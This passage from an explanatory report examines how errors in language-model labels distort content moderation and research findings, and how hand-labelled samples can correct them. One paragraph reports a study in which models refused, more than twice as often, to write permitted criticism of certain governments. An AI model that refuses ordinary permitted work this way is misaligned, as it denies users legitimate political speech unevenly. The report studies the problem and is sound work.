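On a large platform, a small difference in error rates can affect many people. Suppose two groups each write 10 million harmless posts, and a system wrongly flags 3% of the first group's posts and 1% of the second's. The first group receives 300,000 wrongful flags, 200,000 more than the second, even though the system labels 98% of all the posts correctly.

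Appeals wouldn't fix much of this. If the platform removes every flagged post, one author in ten appeals, and reviewers restore 80% of the appealed posts, then 276,000 of the first group's harmless posts stay removed, still three times the second group's 92,000.

Error rates this high are unlikely across everything people post, given Meta's figure of less than 0.1% of content wrongly removed. They are more plausible for posts on a contested subject, as the German comments on immigration showed. But the ratio between the groups can be just as large when the rates are low. If the rates are 0.12% and 0.04%, the average is only 0.08%, but the first group has 12,000 posts wrongly removed and the second has 4,000.

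### Reviewers who see the model's label first

Platforms often present human review as the remedy for a language model's errors. Its value depends on whether reviewers form their own opinions, and people tend to stay close to the first answer they see (anchoring). Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how strongly a language model's suggestions affect annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*

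In the study, 410 crowdworkers labelled excerpts from two collections of recorded conversations, with 200 excerpts in each. One collection came from New York discussions of Covid-19 vaccines and community health, and the other from Boston discussions of local problems before the 2021 mayoral election. The crowdworkers marked which themes each excerpt mentioned, such as vaccine hesitancy, street violence or the cost of housing. Five people labelled each excerpt under every condition.

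Some annotators worked without help. Others saw a list of "suggested tags" from GPT-4, the same list described as coming from AI, or a form with the suggested answers already highlighted. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the plain-list condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and again with GPT-4 on the Boston excerpts. Both models are now old, but the experiment mainly tests how people respond to suggestions.

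The annotators took the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. They didn't work faster. They averaged 54 seconds per New York excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, though some of the extra time went to answering a question about how useful the suggestions were. They also felt more confident in their answers. Telling them the suggestions came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found them.

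Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the effect of the suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues mixed in questions that nearly everyone had answered alike in an earlier trial, and people with suggestions did no worse on them than people without. The suggestions probably had most influence where several answers were reasonable, which is also where moderators most need an independent opinion. Agreement among unaided annotators had been low to moderate, so some of the changed labels may have been improvements, but it is impossible to say how many without correct answers to compare them with.

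The influence also inflated the models' measured performance, which rose significantly when Schroeder and colleagues scored the models against labels from people who had seen the suggestions. A platform that estimates a model's precision from its reviewers' decisions could overestimate it in the same way. Suppose a model flags 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly, and reviewers confirm all the correct flags. If they can't see the model's label, they also reject 80 of the 100 false flags, and the platform estimates a precision of 92%. If seeing the label makes them miss half of those 80, the estimate rises to 96%, although the true figure is 90% in both cases.

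Those decisions may then train the next model. Glickman and Sharot studied such a loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Participants judged whether sets of faces looked more happy or more sad, and they leaned slightly towards "sad". A neural network trained on their answers leaned further that way. New participants who worked with the network then became more biased, and their bias grew more than that of people who worked with other people.

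This is amplification by two of the baselines used for machine labels, because the network was more biased than its training data and the people became more biased than they had been before. But judging faces is very different from judging political speech. Schroeder's material is closer, since people were discussing public health and city politics, but the annotators identified topics and did not decide whether a remark was hateful or which side it supported. Neither experiment measured how moderators with political opinions respond to a model's label on a political post. They might accept labels that match their views and resist those that don't, which would make a label's effect depend on the moderator.

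Platforms could reduce anchoring by asking reviewers to label a random sample of posts without seeing the model's answer. The sample should include posts the model did not flag and, because the German classifiers made some errors with high confidence, posts it labeled with high confidence. The number of restored posts is a poor substitute for this sample. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that the company restores content when it was removed by mistake and when circumstances have changed. Many people whose posts are wrongly removed also never appeal.

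### The Oversight Board's requests

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its content decisions independently. After the March announcement, the Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) responded in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better moderation in languages that Meta had served badly, and reviewers being spared some of the worst material. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

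The co-chairs asked Meta to publish the results of its tests, including adversarial ones, so that the public can see how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones. They also called for regular audits of the models' actual performance and for independent oversight, whether people or machines make the decisions. Publishing the test results would answer the main objection to Meta's precision figures if the company reported them separately for each rule, language and target group, but not if it gave only an overall success rate for each model.

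The Board can examine some consequences of automation through its own cases. According to Meta's reports for late 2025, the Board had agreed for the first time to review the company's approach to disabling accounts. Meta had answered 326 Board recommendations by the end of 2025, and says it has implemented, will implement, or will explore the feasibility of implementing 80% of them. This percentage gives little idea of how much has changed, because exploring feasibility is a weak commitment.

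The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026, found that widely used models from American and Chinese developers were less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. According to Suzor's *An Export We Don't Want*, Board members asked ten models to write critical material about governments and leaders. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the target was Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand or Turkey as when it was Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom or the United States.

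That study measured what the models would write, not how they label other people's writing. A model that won't write a criticism of the Thai government might still correctly judge that a Thai user's criticism breaks no rule, or it might be just as cautious when labeling and flag the post. The Board could test this by giving the models identical criticisms of the ten governments and asking which ones break a platform's rules.

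## Research findings built on machine labels

A platform can remove someone's post because of one wrong label. Researchers usually need only a total, or a relationship between the labels and something else, such as the year or the author's party. Many therefore accept labels that are too inaccurate for judging individual texts, expecting the errors to cancel out in a large collection. That works only if the errors don't vary with whatever the researchers are comparing.

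### Vaccine posts from 2013 to 2022

For *The Shifting Landscape of Vaccine Discourse*, Gyawali, Caragea and colleagues (2025) collected 18.7 million English-language posts about vaccines from X. They drew 2,000 at random from each month and had Llama 3.3 70B label these 240,000 posts as supporting vaccines, opposing them or neither. The share of opposing posts rose sharply from 2021 and had passed the share of supporting posts by late 2022.

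Gyawali and colleagues checked the model's labels by labelling 500 posts by hand. The model agreed with them on 66.32%, about twice the rate expected from random guessing among three labels. They accept that this is too low for exact proportions or for conclusions about individual posters, but argue that it is good enough to show whether opposition rose or fell from month to month. That is reasonable if the model's error stays constant, because a constant error would not change the direction of the trend.

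The claim that opposition overtook support is harder to defend, because it compares their levels. People labelled 192 of the 500 test posts "in favour" and 141 "against". The published precision and recall imply that the model labelled about 225 "in favour" and roughly 240 "against", turning a clear lead for support into a small lead for opposition. If the model's error rates stayed the same and a third of posts were neutral, as in the sample, it would show opposition about ten points ahead when the two sides were level. The real crossover may have come later than late 2022, or not at all.

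### When error rates drift

The finding that opposition rose is more reliable than the crossover, but it depends on the model's error rates staying stable for ten years. Suppose 30% of posts oppose vaccines, and a model misses 30% of these and wrongly labels 15% of the rest "against". It then labels 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.15, or 31.5%, of all posts "against". If new vocabulary raises the share of other posts it wrongly labels from 15% to 25%, the total rises to 38.5%, even though opposition hasn't changed.

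| Situation (false negative rate always 30%) | True opposition | False positive rate | Labelled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 15% | 31.5% |
| Opinion changes, errors don't | 40% | 15% | 37.0% |
| Errors change, opinion doesn't | 30% | 25% | 38.5% |
| Opposition falls while errors increase | 20% | 25% | 34.0% |

A researcher who saw the labelled share reach 38.5% and assumed the old error rates still held would conclude that true opposition had risen to about 43%. In the last row, the labelled share rises from its starting point even though opposition falls by a third.

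The vaccine study contains some signs that this could have happened. It reports that the model made mistakes on posts with aggressive or negative words. One such post complained about the rising age limit for getting the vaccine and ended "KNOCK IT OFF". People labelled it supportive, since the writer evidently wanted a dose, but Llama labelled it "against". In a separate word count, which didn't use Llama, negative words became much more common from late 2021. If the model mistakes anger for opposition, it probably mislabelled more posts as "against" in the same months that apparent opposition grew. But one would also expect more negative words if opposition really grew, so the word count doesn't show which explanation is right.

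The subject of the posts also changed. More than three-quarters of those from 2020 to 2022 were about Covid-19 vaccines, which brought arguments over mandates, eligibility and side effects that the earlier posts can't have contained.

A change in the mix of neutral and supportive posts can also make opposition appear to grow. The model labelled only 23% of neutral posts correctly. The published figures imply that it labelled about half of them "against", compared with at most one in eight supportive posts. If supporters lost interest and neutral news items replaced their posts, more posts would be labelled "against" even though the model's error rates for each kind of post stayed the same.

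Hand-labelling a random sample from each period would show whether the error rates changed. About 200 posts that aren't opposed are enough to measure a false positive rate of 15% to within five points. Five hundred posts spread evenly over ten years would include only about 36 posts a year that aren't opposed, which would widen the margin to about 15 points. The trend in left–right scores for scholarship likewise depends on labelling errors staying stable over six decades.

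### The same hypotheses tested with human and machine labels

*Large Language Model Hacking*, by Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, is the largest attempt to measure how often labelling errors change a published conclusion. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from 21 social science datasets, using at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

They then tested 2,361 hypotheses. A typical one is that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis they ran a regression with the human labels and the same regression with each set of machine labels. The machine labels could lead to four kinds of wrong conclusion:

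- A Type I error is a significant difference in the machine labels where the human labels show none.
- A Type II error is the reverse, a significant difference in the human labels that the machine labels miss.
- A Type S error, for "sign", is a significant difference in both, but in opposite directions.
- A Type M error, for "magnitude", is a significant difference in the same direction but of a different size.

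The headline figure, wrong conclusions in 31% to 50% of cases depending on the model, combines the first three:

risk = (Type I rate + Type II rate + Type S rate) / 2

The Type I rate is a share of the hypotheses where human labels show no difference, and the other two rates are shares of those where they show one. Dividing by two gives both groups equal weight, however many hypotheses each contains. The 31% risk is therefore an average of two error rates and doesn't mean that 31% of the 2,361 hypotheses had errors.

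| Labels from | Overall risk | Type I | Type II | Type S | Average error in size (Type M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% | 77% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% | |

The smallest models did hardly better than random labels. GPT-4o did much better, but even when its labels revealed a real difference, the estimate was within 10% of the one from human labels in only 2.7% of cases. All 18 models are now old, and newer ones should make fewer mistakes, but the gains from size were already shrinking in this test, where going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered Llama's risk by only five percentage points.

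More accurate labels reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion, but not reliably. On one task about school essays, a model with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Solved examples and more detailed prompts reduced the risk slightly. Choosing the model that did best on a hand-labelled sample reduced it by about four percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. The risk was highest for results with p-values near 0.05, the usual significance threshold.

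That last finding is partly due to the significance threshold. Dallas Card, in the blog post *Language Model Hacking*, notes that results near a cut-off are fragile whoever does the labelling. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the machine labels give 0.04, the study counts this as a Type I error, although the two estimates may be almost identical. Card also questions the hypotheses. About half compare groups from the original data, such as parties or authors' genders, and the rest compare artificial groups, such as texts with and without a certain word. That word may affect the model's label, which makes a false relationship more likely than in a study with a well-chosen question.

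The other weak point is the human labels, which Baumann and colleagues treat as correct after removing texts on which annotators disagreed. This makes the test cleaner but removes most of the disagreement, so their failure to find a link between human disagreement and risk is weak evidence that none exists. They compared the models with random labels and random errors, but not with a second team of people. Another team would also have overturned some conclusions, perhaps many of those near the threshold. The study therefore shows that replacing human labels with machine ones often changes the result, but not that machines change it more often than new coders would.

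### Choosing a model for its answer

The figures above cover researchers who pick a reasonable model and prompt and get a wrong result by accident. A dishonest researcher can try many combinations and report the one that gives the desired result. By choosing among all the models and prompts in the study, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, they could hide it in 98.1% of cases and reverse it in 68.3%.

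These numbers are less surprising given that 18 models with at least five prompts each make 90 or more attempts at each hypothesis. With only the seven best models, a false difference was still possible for 69.7% of hypotheses. A sound test that errs one time in 20 would produce at least one false positive in 83% of cases if it were run 35 independent times, which is the number of runs for seven models with five prompts each. Runs of different models on the same texts aren't independent, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing. But they suggest that much of the risk of false findings comes from the number of attempts. Each attempt costs a few dollars with a language model and would take months with human coders.

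Small choices can change a result even when researchers act honestly. In Kotte's tests, changing only the prompt moved one model's estimate of opposition to abortion by nearly 17 points. If researchers publish every combination of choices they tried, not only the last, readers can see how much the result depends on those choices.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stricter remedy. The researcher registers the prompt, the settings and a rule for which models qualify, then uses the first qualifying model that a company releases afterwards. Because that model doesn't exist yet at registration, the researcher can't tune the prompt to it. Ordinary preregistration offers little protection here, because a researcher can try out an existing model in private before registering.

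They tested this on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was whether people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which should be true about half the time. Prompts that produced a false result on one model did not produce one on the next in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the food diaries. In the preregistered test, six of the seven prompts and settings that had produced a false result on the previous model did not do so on the new one, Grok 4.20.

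Some of that failure occurred because chance results didn't recur. The food test used 100 pairs of days and counted anything from 53% upwards as a false result, a threshold that guessing would reach about three times in ten. The method is partly meant to block lucky results, so this doesn't count against it. But about a quarter of the false results survived, and a bias that all models share would survive every time.

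### Errors linked to party or topic

Errors that have nothing to do with the variables in a study usually weaken a relationship. When the machine's score is the explanatory variable and its errors are random,

measured slope = true slope × variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

In the simulation by Fang and colleagues, where noise cut a slope from 0.50 to 0.29, errors must have made up about 42% of the variation in the scores. Noise does not always shrink a slope when a regression has several explanatory variables. If a study of party and hostility controls for topic using noisy topic labels, some of the effect of topic will show up as an effect of party.

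Errors that depend on an explanatory variable are more dangerous. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the formula for a case where a model is slightly generous to one political group and slightly harsh to the other:

measured slope = true slope + covariance(group, error) / variance(group)

For two groups, the added term is the average error in one group minus the average error in the other. Suppose a model overstates the share of hostile posts by three percentage points for party A's supporters and understates it by three for party B's. If the groups are the same size, the overall share is correct, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by six points.

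| True gap (A minus B) | Measured gap | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 6 points | Creates a difference |
| −6 points | 0 points | Hides a difference |
| −3 points | 3 points | Reverses a difference |
| 6 points | 12 points | Doubles a difference |

This is why a correct total is poor reassurance, even when the errors cancel out exactly, as one model's did on hate speech. Yang and Wang explain that a regression is unbiased only if the errors average zero at every combination of the explanatory variables. In a study of party and topic, they must average zero among party A's posts on immigration, party B's posts on immigration, party A's posts on tax and so on. The over-flagging of particular topics on German TikTok would violate this condition, and so would a model that reacts to party names.

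Highly accurate labels can still make a study's findings unreliable. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a study in which 90% of the labels were correct. The study's 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, did so only 40% of the time.

The same thing can happen outside politics. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), prestige cues moved the models' scores by 12 to 13 points. A study that used such scores to test whether prestigious organisations do better would find that they do, partly because the cues themselves had raised the scores.

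### Correcting an estimate with hand labels

If people label a random sample of the same texts, they can measure the machine's average error and subtract it:

corrected share = machine share in the whole collection + average of (human label − machine label) in the sample

Suppose the machine labels 38.5% of 240,000 vaccine posts "against". In a random sample of 500 posts, it labels 190 "against", while people label 150 "against". The machine's count is too high by 40 posts in 500, or 8 percentage points. Subtracting 8 points from 38.5% gives a corrected share of 30.5%. The true figure in the earlier example was 30%, and the remaining half point is sampling error.

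In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this into a general method for averages, medians and regressions. It needs no assumption about how or why the model errs.

Egami and colleagues reached a closely related method, design-based supervised learning, by another route. They first train a small program on the hand-labelled texts to predict the human label from the machine label and other information. They then give every text a corrected value:

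corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of selection

The second term applies only to texts that people labelled. If they labelled 100 of 10,000 texts at random, each text had a 0.01 probability of being labelled, and each error counts 100 times because it stands for 100 texts. The program never predicts labels for texts that it learned from, since that would make its errors look too small. The researcher then runs the regression on the corrected values.

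This also corrects errors linked to party. In the example with a six-point distortion, the corrected values would average three points lower than the machine labels for party A's posts and three points higher for party B's, so the false gap would disappear. The overall correction would be zero because the errors cancel. The hand-labelled sample has to contain enough posts from each party for the corrections to be precise.

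### The cost in precision

The corrected estimate is only as certain as the measurement of the error. For a share, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the 95% margin as

1.96 × √(variance of (machine − human) / n + variance of machine labels / N)

where n is the number of hand-labelled texts and N the number that only the machine labelled. With 240,000 machine labels the second part nearly vanishes. The first part can be large. In the vaccine example the machine is wrong on about 26% of posts, and the correction turns out to be less precise than throwing the machine labels away.

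| Estimate of a true share of 30%, with 500 hand labels | Margin |
|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | ±4.0 points |
| Corrected, machine wrong on 26% of posts | ±4.5 points |
| The same, with less weight on the machine | ±3.6 points |
| Corrected, machine wrong on 6.5% of posts | ±2.2 points |

The more accurate machine makes 500 hand labels as informative as about 1,600. As a rough rule, the plain correction beats hand labels alone only if the machine mislabels less than p × (1 − p) of the texts, where p is the prevalence. At 30% prevalence, the limit is 21%. At 1% prevalence, which is still higher than most estimates for hate speech, the limit is about 1%.

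*PPI++* (2023) removes this disadvantage by automatically choosing a weight between 0 and 1 for the machine labels. A weight of 0 ignores the labels, and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. The third row of the table uses a weight of about 0.4. Another improvement is to keep the model's probabilities rather than only its labels. A post that the model considers 51% likely to be opposed gets the same label as one it considers 99% likely, and *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that discarding the probabilities can noticeably affect precision.

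Real data show the same pattern. Egami and colleagues used Flan-UL2, an early open model, to estimate how common various categories were in published datasets, with 100 hand labels for each.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Typical error, machine only | Typical error, hand labels only | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 points | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 points | 3.7 points | 3.2 points |
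| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 points | 5.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Hate speech | 36% | 10.1 points | 3.7 points | 3.6 points |

The gain over hand labels was modest on misinformation and close to zero on toxicity and hate speech. On emotion, the uncorrected labels gave the closest estimates on average, but their confidence intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time, compared with 94% after correction. A researcher with no hand labels could not have known that the uncorrected labels gave good estimates on emotion and very bad ones on toxicity.

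### How corrections did in the large replication

Baumann and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning and a related method, confidence-driven inference, in which people label the texts the model is most likely to get wrong. Mixing human and machine labels without a correction left Type I error rates at 30% to 38%. Confidence-driven inference lowered them to about the intended 5% with 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also lowered them a lot. But the corrections raised Type II error rates by up to 60 percentage points.

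Most of this increase comes from accounting for uncertainty in the machine labels. The uncorrected analysis treats thousands of these labels as if they were all correct, so its margins of error are far too narrow and it finds many differences, some real and some false. With realistic margins, small differences are no longer statistically significant.

On average, human labels alone did better than either correction. With 1,000 human labels and no machine labels, the overall risk was about 20%, the lowest of any method. With very few human labels, adding a strong model's labels could still help. Card finds the success of human labels alone surprising, since in theory a correction should tend to beat the same human labels alone, and wonders whether a few odd cases distort the average. Card also cites a second replication, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, in which design-based supervised learning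 needed some 800 to 1,000 human labels before it became worthwhile.

Part of the answer is that inaccurate labels add little precision, and several of these tasks were hard for the models. The method must also learn its predictions from the hand-labelled texts, and it can learn little from 100 examples. Reporting the results separately for accurate and inaccurate models would show whether this fully explains the puzzle.

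### What a correction assumes

The researcher must know each text's chance of being selected for hand labelling, and no text may have a chance of zero. Picking examples that look interesting breaks this condition. So does hand-labelling only posts from 2015 and applying the correction to posts from 2022, because the error in the machine labels may have changed. To follow opinion over time, researchers need to hand-label a random sample from every period.

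The prompt should also be final before researchers use the hand labels to measure the error. If they revise the prompt until the machine's labels match the hand labels on those 500 posts, the error rate will probably be lower on those posts than on the other 239,500, and the correction will be too small.

These methods correct totals and relationships but not individual labels. For example, a platform could use them to learn that it removes too many posts in some dialect, but not which posts to restore.

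Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, offer a method for researchers who can't get good hand labels. It combines three or more sets of machine labels and estimates each set's error rates from the pattern of agreement among them. Instead of hand labels, it relies on the assumption that the models err independently once the true label and the measured features of the text are taken into account. This assumption can hold even if all the models make more errors on long or sarcastic posts, as long as the features capture length and sarcasm. Using different model families makes the assumption more plausible, and with more than three models a researcher can partly test it. But if the models share a bias that no measured feature captures, the method will treat their agreement as evidence that they are right.

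### Biased reference labels

Every correction based on hand labels moves the estimate towards the share the human labellers would have found in the whole collection. If 30% of posts oppose vaccines but the labellers would call 34% opposed, the correction changes a machine estimate of 38.5% to 34%, but it also changes a correct machine estimate of 30% to 34%. Egami and colleagues list inaccurate hand labels among the limits of their method. Xu and colleagues similarly warn that a model tuned to match people ever more closely on ambiguous tasks may, beyond a certain point, be learning their subjective biases.

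Adding more machine labels doesn't correct their bias. If the labellers are five points harsher on one party's supporters, the estimated gap will still be five points off, but its margin of error will shrink, so the result will look more certain.

Researchers can at least check how much a result depends on who labels the data. They could have two groups with different politics, or speakers and non-speakers of a dialect, label the same random sample, then run the correction separately with each group's labels. If one group's labels give a six-point gap between the parties and the other's give a one-point gap, the groups disagree about what counts as hostile, and the researchers will have to justify a definition before they can report the gap.
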